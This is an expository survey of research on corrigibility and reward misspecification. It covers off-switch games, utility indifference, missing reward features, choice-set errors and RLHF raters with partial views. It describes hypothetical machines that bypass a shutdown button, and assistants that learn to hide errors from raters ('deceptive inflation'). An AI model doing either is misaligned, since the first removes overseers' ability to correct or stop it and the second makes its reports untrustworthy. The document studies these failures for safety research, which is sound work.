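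In Carey's game, no fixed reward for shutting down works for both faulty and working machines. If the reward is below 2, the faulty machine still prefers to carry on, so it treats any shutdown order as a mistake and bypasses the button. If the reward is above 2, a working machine prefers shutting down to any other action. Carey uses a large reward, so every machine shuts down and the game is worth 0 to the human.

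Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, defends a related idea. An AI's primary goal would be to get itself shut down, and useful work would be a secondary goal if that failed. A system too weak to cause its own shutdown would keep working, while a sufficiently capable one would shut down, much as a safety valve opens at a set pressure. That could guard against a machine being more capable than expected. It wouldn't help the human in Carey's game, because all her working machines can reach the button.

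### Utility indifference

A subtler approach is to calculate the compensation from the machine's expectations. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator in case the AI defects. The AI would normally try to take control of the detonator, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up exactly as much as surviving.

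Let u be the AI's utility function and X the event that triggers the detonator. Armstrong leaves the AI's utility unchanged if X does not happen. If X does happen, its new utility is

v = u − (average u if X happens) + (average u if X does not happen)

Both averages cover only outcomes with the same history up to X. The AI now expects the same utility whether or not X happens, so it gains nothing by changing the probability of X. The designers don't have to understand u, which makes the method attractive for an AI with an undiscovered fault. The compensation adjusts automatically, whether the AI expects 2 or 54. Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement for X, so that its probability stays fixed, and warns that an AI that redesigns itself might find ways to undermine the arrangement.

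Carey tries a version of this that he calls very naive. When the machine shuts down, it receives the reward it expected when it reached the button, so it has no reason to resist once it is there. But it decides earlier whether to go to the button, and a difference of 0.01 in expected reward can settle that decision. If the detour earns the machine 0.01 less, it goes to the button and the human can again get 0.9. If the detour earns it 0.01 more, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it takes the detour and the game again loses her 50.

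The designers could instead give the machine the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown. Shutting down and avoiding shutdown would then be equally rewarding, and the theory wouldn't determine which the machine chooses. If the human broke the tie, the machine would defer to her every time, because it would be indifferent wherever it could shut down, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey doesn't solve this problem.

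One of the more careful versions is in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which describes a robot that gives out age wristbands at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. One remedy bases the drinks reward only on customers whose ID a human has checked at random, and the robot can't influence these checks. The robot then gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults. However, the analysis assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, which is a strong assumption for a machine that may contain programming errors.

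Carey and Everitt (2023) conclude in *Human Control* that utility indifference removes the incentive to influence the shutdown instruction but leaves other gaps. An indifferent agent may neglect equipment that it uses only for shutting down, or may build other agents that resist correction. A later variant, causal indifference, closes those two gaps but gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed. According to Carey and Everitt, no algorithm had yet made a system accept correction across all the plausible toy examples.

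### The reward that the machine can't represent

The off-switch theorems don't apply here because they assume that the machine has the correct posterior. Milli and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they prove that a robot does at least as well on average by following its own estimate as by following orders. A machine can't have the correct posterior if its reward space doesn't contain the human's reward. When θ is 1, the risky path is worth −50 to the human and the safe path is worth 1. The faulty machine can only represent someone for whom these paths are worth 2 and 1, or 54 and 1. Its prior over θ is exactly right, but the reward it assigns to θ = 1 is wrong.

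A wrong sign would do much less damage in a wider reward space. Suppose the designer had also allowed θ to be −1, with the same prior probability as 0 and 1. The faulty formula would then give −50 for the risky path at θ = −1. After one order for the safe path, the machine would settle on θ = −1 and behave correctly by obeying, even though that is the wrong label for her reward.

The designer could also tell the machine that its formula may be faulty. A single order for the safe path would then stop the machine, even if it gave the correct formula a probability of only 10 per cent. But this repair covers only a mistake that the designer thought of. Carey argues that to be safe in general, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning on that scale is intractable. The designer would need approximations, which would also have to be free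 of critical bugs.

Soares and colleagues had raised the same worry about uncertainty as a safeguard. Their example is a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The system would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if people tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. The mistake is in the reward formula, and the system is uncertain only about how to score well on it.

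Milli and colleagues propose a test that could detect some of these errors. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often it would have chosen the same action using its own model. If the match is poor, it continues to obey. In a repeated version of Carey's game, this test would detect the sign error when θ is 1, because the human would keep ordering a path that the robot would never choose using the faulty model.

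In Carey's counterexample, a machine can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one when it acts for itself. Because it records both as the same action, it appears to predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period. It therefore passes the test and then performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, the human can no longer switch it off.

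### One small verified part

A natural reply is that this is a complaint about bugs, which can defeat any method. A contributor to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* takes roughly this view in a comment below the post. They grant that misspecification is a real problem but say that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly", although some methods are more fragile than others. They add that, as far as they know, the inventors of CIRL never believed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

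Carey's answer depends on what a shutdown button is for. It is a last resort for when other assurances have failed, including when the machine is already ignoring its operators. If the button works only when the prior, the reward formula and the list of actions are free of critical errors, it can't do that job. Some part of the system has to work, of course. Carey wants that part to be a module small enough for its designers to verify rigorously, and he sets three conditions:

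- The module can override the machine's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The machine has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The machine has some small incentive to keep it.

All three have to hold even if the rest of the system has large errors. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

His own game suggests that this is harder than it sounds. The hard-coded shutdown meets the first condition, and it was working perfectly when the faulty machine bypassed it. Whether a machine has an incentive to bypass the module depends on its other rewards, which nobody has verified. The argument for a last resort that tolerates errors elsewhere still seems right, but verifying the module's code is not enough to provide one.

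Later proposals also try to secure the incentives. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, constructs a safety layer that agents have an incentive to protect, and proves that it works in a large class of settings without hostile forces. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of problems, so it ranks separate safety rewards strictly above the task reward. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task.

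Strict priority would help in Carey's game, because no task reward, whether 2 or 54, could outweigh the instruction to shut down. But the designers would have to get the sign of the safety reward right and make it cover bypassing the button as well as disobeying.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related criticism that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to optimise the human's utility. The paper calls building such an agent a difficult open problem in itself, and offers a method that designers could apply to any goal.

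### Fragile even without the error

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* finds that the off-switch result can also fail when the machine's model is correct. Besides human error and the downside of asking, which the hotel and mug examples covered, the post examines repeated play. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 1. The machine proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. The machine correctly concludes that a is not worth doing, but stays on because it has 99 rounds left to find out about b.

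The post's remedy is to let her say "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the machine off. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the machine has no incentive to stay on.

When the machines in the post fail, they usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human has just rejected. Carey's faulty machine, by contrast, takes exactly the path the human told it not to take. This supports another commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, who would have focused on misspecification rather than irrationality. The commenter argues that a human's irrationality does little damage if the machine knows exactly how she errs. On this view, an assistance game lets people correct the machine's beliefs about its objective, but not higher-level errors, such as errors in how it forms those beliefs.

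### Evidence that doesn't help

Better reasoning would not correct the sign error, because the faulty machine has already calculated correctly from the formula it was given. A more capable machine might only be better at finding ways around the button.

Repeating the order would not correct it either. Under the human model in Carey's game, the faulty machine treats an order for the safe path as a slip, equally improbable whether θ is 0 or 1, so it learns nothing from the order. With the softmax rule from the kitchen example, the machine would learn something false. If β is 1, it expects someone with θ = 0 to order the safe path about 27 per cent of the time and someone with θ = 1 almost never to do so. It would therefore become nearly certain that θ is 0, when in fact θ is 1.

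Giving the machine the true value of θ would not help, because it would then expect 54 from the risky path. By both checks this is a goal error, although one could rewrite a sign error as a wrong model of the human without changing the machine's behavior. A programmer who could stop the machine and edit its code could fix the error by changing one character.

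## A reward space that lacks something the human cares about

Carey's faulty machine took the right quantity into account but gave it the wrong sign. A designer can also leave a quantity out. Many machines of this kind compute reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome, such as how long a job takes or how much noise it makes. They learn the weights from what the person does. If the sum has no term for noise, no choice of weights describes someone who cares about noise, and the machine has to use the other features to explain all of her behavior.

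### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses that the machine starts with. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Robert Berk with the first study of what happens to the posterior when all of them are false. His *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses. That set contains only the truth if the model is correct, and otherwise depends on the model, the hypotheses that the prior allows and the actual distribution of the observations.

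Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a version that covers very rich models. In their version, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

D = average of ln( p₀(x) / p(x) )

Here p₀(x) is the real probability of an observation x, p(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, and the average is over observations as they really occur. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right. The divergence decides the outcome because Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis by multiplying the probabilities, under it, of everything the machine observed, and in the long run this product is largest for the hypothesis with the smallest divergence.

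The posterior therefore settles on the least bad fit, and more data makes the machine more confident in it. The machine can't get closer to the true reward, because its prior gave that reward no probability.

When two hypotheses fit equally badly, a Bayesian can still become strongly convinced that one is better. Suppose the person in the kitchen likes tea and coffee equally, but the designer allowed only for tea drinkers and coffee drinkers. With a noise level of 1, each cup of tea multiplies the odds that she is a tea drinker by e (about 2.7), and each cup of coffee divides them by e. After 100 mornings, someone who chooses at random could easily have made 55 teas and 45 coffees. A machine that started from even odds would then put the odds of "tea drinker" at about 22,000 to 1. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect.

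Over a longer period the machine would keep switching between the two answers, nearly certain of each in turn. Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never converges. The machine does no harm here, since she is happy with either drink, but its confidence means very little. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) makes the general point about credible sets, the ranges that should contain the right value with a stated probability. Under misspecification, the actual probability can be arbitrarily far from the stated one.

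### Speed and quiet

Suppose that someone has a cleaning robot with two programmes, one fast and loud and the other slow and quiet. Speed is worth 1 to her and quiet is worth 1.85. She chooses by the softmax rule with a noise level of 1, so she picks the fast programme with probability

e¹ / (e¹ + e^1.85) ≈ 0.30

The designer thought of speed but not of noise. In the machine's reward space, the fast programme is worth w and the slow one is worth 0, where w can be positive or negative. The machine expects her to pick the fast programme with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and the value of w that makes this 0.30 is

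w = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

She likes speed, but the machine concludes that she dislikes it. After 100 choices, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.22 and is nearly four standard errors from zero. After 1,000 choices, it is about twelve standard errors from zero.

The mistake has not harmed her so far, because the slow programme is better for her and the machine would pick it every time, whereas she picks it only 70 per cent of the time. When she fits a quieter motor, both programmes make the same noise. The fast one is now better for her by 1, but the machine still picks the slow one. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level failed in much the same way, because the right and wrong targets had required the same behaviour until the situation changed.

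With w at −0.85, the machine predicts her choices between the two original programmes exactly, so the divergence is zero. However long it watches her choose between these two, it will find no evidence that its reward space omits something she cares about.

The estimate also depends on which choices the machine sees. When both programmes are equally quiet, she picks the fast one 73 per cent of the time. The table shows what the machine learns from different mixtures of choices.

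| Choices where fast also means loud | How often she picks fast | Fitted weight on speed | Machine's pick when both are equally quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 | slow |
| 80% | 39% | −0.47 | slow |
| 50% | 52% | +0.06 | fast |
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 | fast |

The true weight is 1 in every row. In the third row, a person with two firm preferences looks like someone who barely cares about speed or chooses almost at random.

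### Missing features make a robot less obedient

Milli and colleagues simulated the effect of missing features in their game of repeated orders. The human has a random weight for each of ten features. In each round she orders one of ten actions, whose feature values are also random, and her noise level is 2. The researchers gave the robot too few or too many features and measured its obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward the human gets compared with a robot that always follows orders.

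With the right features, the robot has a positive advantage over one that obeys blindly, because it learns what the human wants and stops copying her mistakes. With surplus features, the robot is more obedient, but its advantage is still positive and eventually reaches the same maximum. With missing features, the robot is less obedient than it should be, and its advantage can be negative.

As in Carey's game, the robot follows an order only if at least one of its possible rewards would justify it. If those rewards depend on only one feature, the best action is the one with the most or the least of that feature, so the robot can follow only two of the ten possible orders. With ten features and random values, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights.

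The cleaning robot shows how the advantage can become negative. Suppose it has learned a weight of −0.85 and always picks the slow programme. It earns her 0.25 more per job than obeying would when the programmes differ in noise, but 0.73 less when they are equally quiet. She would do better with blind obedience if the programmes were equally quiet in more than about a quarter of the jobs.

Further learning doesn't fix the problem. If the choices the robot learns from are split evenly between the two kinds, the weight rises to +0.06 and the robot switches to the fast programme for every job, including the loud ones. On the same mixture of jobs, the robot still earns her 0.16 less per job than it would by obeying.

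### Why a wrong noise level can be harmless

Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot, which ignores the prior, can tolerate a wrong noise level because the softmax probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by the noise level. If the designer assumes a noise level of 4 when the real one is 2, the robot doubles all its weights, and the same action still scores highest. With an assumed noise level of 2, the cleaning robot would estimate w at −1.7 instead of −0.85, and would pick the slow programme either way.

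The Bayes-optimal robot acts on its posterior mean, which depends on a prior with a fixed scale. It can't simply double its weights, because the doubled weights may be much less probable under the prior. The assumed noise level therefore determines how far her orders can move the robot from its prior. Her orders outweigh the prior when that level is near zero, but not when it is large. For example, after the same single cup, the kitchen machine brewed tea at a noise level of 1 and coffee at 2.

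Milli and colleagues suggest that this may explain the practical success of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which amounts to maximum likelihood with the noise level fixed at 1. They also take it as a reason to prefer an approximation over the theoretically optimal robot. But the approximation does not protect against a missing feature. The cleaning robot's estimate of −0.85, for example, was a maximum-likelihood estimate.

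### Ten orders as a test

Milli and colleagues designed their initial period of obedience, or burn-in, to detect missing features. In their simulations it lasts ten orders. For each order, the maximum-likelihood robot fits weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to the ordered action.

A robot with enough features should pass almost every time, because some set of weights will usually explain a single order. The robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues don't know of a similarly simple property for testing the Bayes-optimal robot.

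The test can succeed only if she gives orders that no weights explain. She can't give such an order when choosing between two programmes that differ in speed, because a positive weight explains one choice and a negative weight explains the other, so the cleaning robot would pass all ten checks.

A third programme would change that. Suppose it runs at half speed and is now the only quiet one. She would choose it about 74 per cent of the time, but no weight on speed makes this middle programme the best, so the robot would fail most of its checks and keep obeying.

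### Corrections that fit nothing the robot knows

The burn-in test produces a single result for the whole reward space. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) assess each correction separately. They argue that any model will fail to capture the motives behind some human actions, so a robot should consider both which of its hypotheses is right and whether any of them is.

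A robot arm carries a cup while a person stands nearby and can push the arm to correct its path. In the main example, she pushes it away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the arm's height above the table, which the robot does have a feature for, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table.

Bobu and colleagues' solution relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then compares it with the actual push. Suppose, to simplify, that she pushes with a force of 10 sideways and 3 downwards. A downward push of 3 would have lowered the arm just as much. If effort is the square of the force, she has spent 109 where 9 would have been enough. With β as the noise level, the robot's estimate is

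β = 2 × (effort spent − smallest sufficient effort) / k

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. An efficient push gives a low noise level, and the robot learns from it as usual. A wasteful push gives a high one, and the robot infers that she was probably correcting something it doesn't know about. The more probable this is, the less it changes its weights. If it were certain, it wouldn't change them at all.

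Bobu and colleagues first recorded pushes from 12 people and found that corrections to features in the robot's model looked significantly less noisy than other corrections. They then had 12 people correct a robot that held the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and whose model sometimes lacked the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot's path was significantly closer to the desired one than that of a robot that learned from every push, but the two did not differ significantly when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot.

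This protects what the robot already has right, but the robot ignores her push and keeps passing too close to her. Bobu and colleagues say that ideally the robot would also identify the missing feature, but that a single correction gives it very little information for doing so.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a more fundamental limit in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a later version that also covers demonstrations. A robot can sometimes explain a person's input fairly well even though she wants something outside its reward space, and it then mistakes the misspecification for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with richer reward spaces, which are more likely to contain a hypothesis that fits the input. The remedy is to collect much more input, until no single hypothesis can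 explain all of it.

Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of extra features, which make a robot more obedient. But extra features may also make it harder to notice that another feature is still missing.

### Asking the person

She could also tell the robot what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that lets people correct a robot in ordinary language. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the robot's current features can account for the remark. If they can't, the model proposes a new feature, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to measure it. It then extends the feature to other electronic devices and removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

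The researchers tested the system on seven simulated navigation tasks that needed different combinations of adding, generalising and removing features. On a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst, its average scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. A rival method that could only add features scored 1.00 when that was all the task needed, but 0.59 when the robot also had to remove one. When the researchers gave five successive corrections, the rival methods got worse as they accumulated spurious features. In a study with 12 people, participants rated the new system significantly higher for understanding their intent than either of the two rivals they tried.

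These results are another reason to qualify the advice about extra features. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the feature values are random and unrelated, and the robot sees many orders, so it can learn that an irrelevant feature has no weight. A household robot may see only a few demonstrations in which several features vary together. *Masked IRL* (2025) reports that adding language as an input to a reward model isn't enough, because the model easily overfits to spurious correlations. If data is plentiful, an extra feature is still a better error than a missing one, because the robot can learn to give the extra feature zero weight but can't give any weight to a feature it lacks.

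The language system's main weakness is that it relies on a language model's common sense. According to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Those are probably the preferences a designer is most likely to have left out.

In other recent systems, the robot asks the questions, but about features it already has. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that when people teach a robot by demonstration, the features they attend to vary little between attempts. If a feature varies widely, the person may not care about it, or may have been unable to attend to it while doing everything else. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

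In their study with 12 people, the learned reward improved on average only when the robot had named the feature, and the gain was small (0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1). The gain also depended on the robot's model of the teacher, which included the assumption that people had concentrated on the named feature. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two paths the person prefers. The robot discards its conclusions about the neglected features and starts again from a flat prior over their weights. After five questions in simulation, its learned reward was on average 13 per cent better than the standard method's, and the largest gain in any test was 30.8 per cent.

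Both of Merker and colleagues' methods assume a list of candidate features, so they can find a feature that the teacher neglected but not one missing from the list. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a similar limit because it models a conversation as an assistance game with a defined set of possible intents and a fixed model of the user. The assistant's questions can help it find out which of those intents the user has, but not that she has one outside the set.

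Asking the human questions can even reinforce the error when the reward space is incomplete. If the cleaning robot asked her to choose between its two original programmes, she would usually pick the slow one, and the robot would become more confident that she dislikes speed.

### Evidence within the model and evidence against it

Better reasoning doesn't help the cleaning robot, because −0.85 is already the best weight it can find.

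More evidence can help if the robot uses it to test its model. If the robot only updates within the model, each choice adjusts the weight on speed and makes the robot surer of that weight. The choices are evidence against the model when even the best weight predicts them badly. When the two original programmes are the only options, the model predicts the choices exactly, so they provide no evidence against it.

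When loud and quiet fast programmes are equally common, there is plenty of evidence that the robot's model lacks a feature. The robot expects her to pick the fast programme 52 per cent of the time whether it is loud or quiet, but she picks it 30 per cent of the time in one case and 73 per cent in the other. After 200 choices, a model with both features would typically make her behaviour more than a million times as probable as the robot's model does. Bayes' rule makes no use of this evidence, because it only compares the robot's hypotheses with one another. To notice the pattern, the robot would need a separate check on its predictions and some way to tell the two kinds of job apart, such as the date she changed the motor.

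*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one such check. It adds a hidden factor to each recorded episode to represent any relevant information the records lack, and uses the factor's size to indicate how much could be missing. The larger the factor, the more cautiously the learned reward should be treated.

A designer can't give the missing feature a prior probability without knowing what it is. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how people revise their causal models, describes an agent who knows that her models may be incomplete but can't say what they leave out. She therefore estimates how likely each action is to surprise her and how valuable it would be to learn something she couldn't have foreseen. A cleaning robot that reasoned this way might try unfamiliar combinations of speed and noise, and so come across the evidence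 against its model.

Without any such addition, the missing feature produces a goal error by both checks, because the robot pursues the wrong target competently and further choices of the same kind make it more confident. Milli and colleagues' test and Bobu and colleagues' method can limit the damage, by making the robot obey or by stopping it from learning the wrong thing, but neither gives it the right target. A robot that can add features from what people say can correct its target, so its error is closer to an inference error. She still has to mention the noise, because repeatedly choosing the slow programme gives the robot no reason to add a feature.

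## A wrong model of what the human could choose or see

The cleaning robot misread its owner because its reward space left out noise. A robot with a complete reward space can still misread her if it is wrong about the options she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper whose supermarket stocks an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking pack that contains more peanuts. She notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that believes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

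The kitchen machine made the same mistake when the coffee tin was empty. But here the cheap pack was on the shelf, so a designer who checked the stock would have found nothing wrong with the machine's list of options.

### Three shopping trips

Suppose the machine starts with even odds between two hypotheses: that she likes flashy packaging, and that she wants more peanuts for less money. It assumes that both packs were open to her. On that assumption she would buy the flashy pack with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. (Softmax choice gives these figures if the noise level is 1 and the preferred pack is worth about 2.2 more to her.) Each flashy pack multiplies the odds by 9, so after three trips they are

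(0.9 / 0.1)³ = 729

to 1 that she likes flashy packaging. With the true choice set, she had one pack to choose from and would have bought it whatever her tastes. The probability is 1 under both hypotheses, and the odds stay even however often she shops.

A designer who isn't sure what she notices can let the machine be unsure too. Say it gives a 50 per cent chance to her never noticing the cheap pack. After n flashy packs in a row, the odds are then

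(1 + 0.9ⁿ) / (1 + 0.1ⁿ)

which is about 1.7 after three trips and 1.35 after ten. The odds never reach 2 and eventually drift back towards even, because even someone who loved the packaging would occasionally have bought the other pack. A long unbroken run suggests that she doesn't see it.

### Which wrong choice sets do harm

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by comparing the human's real choice set with the one the machine assumes. Each class has a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the best option in the two sets combined was open to her (A) or not (B). The number shows whether the machine's set is smaller than hers (1), larger (2) or partly overlapping (3). There is no B1 because, if the machine's set is only part of hers, every option in the combined set is open to her. They also leave out cases where she picks an option outside the machine's assumed set, since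 the machine can recognise those as errors and fall back on safe behaviour.

The tests of the five classes used simulated grids containing lava and a goal square. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in her choice set, and the robot inferred how much she valued avoiding lava and saving time. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by inferring with the wrong choice set instead of the right one. It can be negative because a wrong set sometimes happens to make the robot more confident in the correct answer.

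| Class | Was the best option open to her? | Options the machine assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | too few | 0.04 |
| A2 | yes | too many | −0.04 |
| A3 | yes | some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | too many | 0.228 |
| B3 | no | some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to how well the robot did. A few very bad cases, including one with a regret of 24.7, account for most of the B3 average. Each class had only 24 cases, so the exact averages don't mean much.

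Swapping the human's set with the machine's turns a case of A1 into a case of A2, and vice versa, and the regret changes sign. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the human would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version. Real designers are unlikely to meet the second condition, because someone who lists the routes a person could take will probably forget limits on her knowledge and attention more often than invent limits she doesn't have.

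The extreme cases in B3 arise when her choice is the worst of the options the machine thinks she had. In one example, she can choose only between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes that she could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, but not the other bad one. Her route is the longest the robot considers and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes both lava and delay, when she dislikes both.

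Freedman and colleagues say this can happen only in B3. In B2, the machine's set includes everything the human could choose, so it normally contains something worse than what she chose. Their argument doesn't hold when she had only one option. The peanut shopper, whose case belongs to B2, had only one option, and the machine learns the reverse of what she wants.

Another experiment tested a more natural mistake. The human considers only routes that end at the goal, because that is what "goal" means to her, while the robot treats the goal as one feature among several. The robot therefore assumes that she rejected a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. Including that one extra route was enough to cause a regret of 0.666.

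Their tentative advice is to give the machine a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This seems sensible when the best option was probably open to her. It wouldn't have helped the shopper, whose machine already assumed too many options.

### Raters who see only the log

A person can also have all the options the machine thinks she has, but not see what they involve. This is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. Raters compare pairs of attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the system learns to produce attempts that the reward model scores highly.

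Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what the system did. In their model, a rater forms a belief about what happened and compares attempts by their average value under that belief, with softmax noise. The standard method assumes she saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each attempt looks to her, which can differ from how good it is.

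In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit that depends on the drivers) normally, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only the log, so if it mentions only the drivers, she can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. The drivers alone are worth 1 to her, and drivers with working CUDA are worth 11. A visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5.

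In the table's two cases, a silent log makes her 50 per cent sure of a hidden failure if CUDA installs successfully half the time, and 90 per cent sure if it succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

| What the assistant does | Case 1: true value | Case 1: how it looks | Case 2: true value | Case 2: how it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
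| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the policy scores higher by making the rater overestimate it more than she would overestimate the best policy. In the second case, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but a silent log looks terrible to this rater. So it attempts an installation that will probably fail, and logs the failure to show that it hid nothing. They call this *overjustification*, where the system gives up real reward so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that any policy that looks best to the rater but is not truly best shows at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation.

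Making raters more suspicious fixes the problem only in the first case, where the assistant learns the right policy once the rater's suspicion exceeds five sixths. In the second case, no level of suspicion produces the right policy.

The problem has also occurred in experiments. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. The paper also cites later experiments in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

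### Modelling what the rater believes

Lang and colleagues then gave a learner a correct model of the rater's beliefs and compared this learner with the standard one in four settings, two of which are in the table. The standard learner chose the wrong policy in all four, while the learner with the correct model chose the right policy in three.

The assistant still hid errors in the first case. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the learner can infer from the human's ratings only an average of the values she gives to these two outcomes. A reward function that greatly favours suppressing the messages can fit her ratings perfectly. Everything the learner assumes about her is true, so this ambiguity isn't misspecification. The second case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the right answer there to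 luck.

When there is no such ambiguity, they prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a correspondingly small error in the inferred values. A designer would then need only a roughly correct account of what raters believe, but even that is hard to write down if it has to give a probability for every possible history behind every possible log.

Lang and Forré propose a more manageable version, in which the rater judges an attempt by a list of features she believes it has. If the designer knows that she thought the hand was holding the ball, the machine can treat her approval as approval of grasping. The designer doesn't need her exact list, as long as the assumed model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and feedback interpreted through it leaves no ambiguity. They suggest adapting large pretrained models to provide this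 representation, but have not tested this. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) models the same gap between what an agent does and what its evaluators see as a game between the agent and a monitor.

### When a correct model still leads to hiding

An assistant in an assistance game tries to increase the human's reward, and treats her rating only as evidence about that reward. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show how this can give the assistant a reason to reveal errors instead of hiding them. In their example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she does best by not running it, and gets 0. With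 a log, she runs it only when CUDA works, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging back on, even though this exposes its failures.

Yet they also prove that an assistant with exactly her goals sometimes has to give her less information. They call an action *observation interference* if it gives her less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three separate incentives for it, none of which requires the assistant's model of her to be wrong.

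One incentive is to pass on something only the assistant knows. Suppose the human is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't tell her, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The filtered list also gives her information if she knows how the assistant filters it. This incentive disappears if the assistant can send her messages.

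The assistant may also interfere with what the human sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose, for example, that she is picking between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing, and the assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and a graphics machine for her. It makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine, so that if she simply picks the one she prefers, her choice reveals which type she likes. The assistant has no incentive to do this if the two can communicate freely, or if she plays optimally and uses her choice as a signal.

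The last incentive comes from the human's own mistakes. She has to choose between two command options, and the assistant can show her either a full manual or a short summary. The summary shows her which option is better, and she expects that option to be worth 4 and the other 0. The manual also gives the exact difference, which is equally likely to be 1 or 7. With a noise level of 1, she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when the difference is small. But if her noise level is above about 1.3, she does better with the manual.

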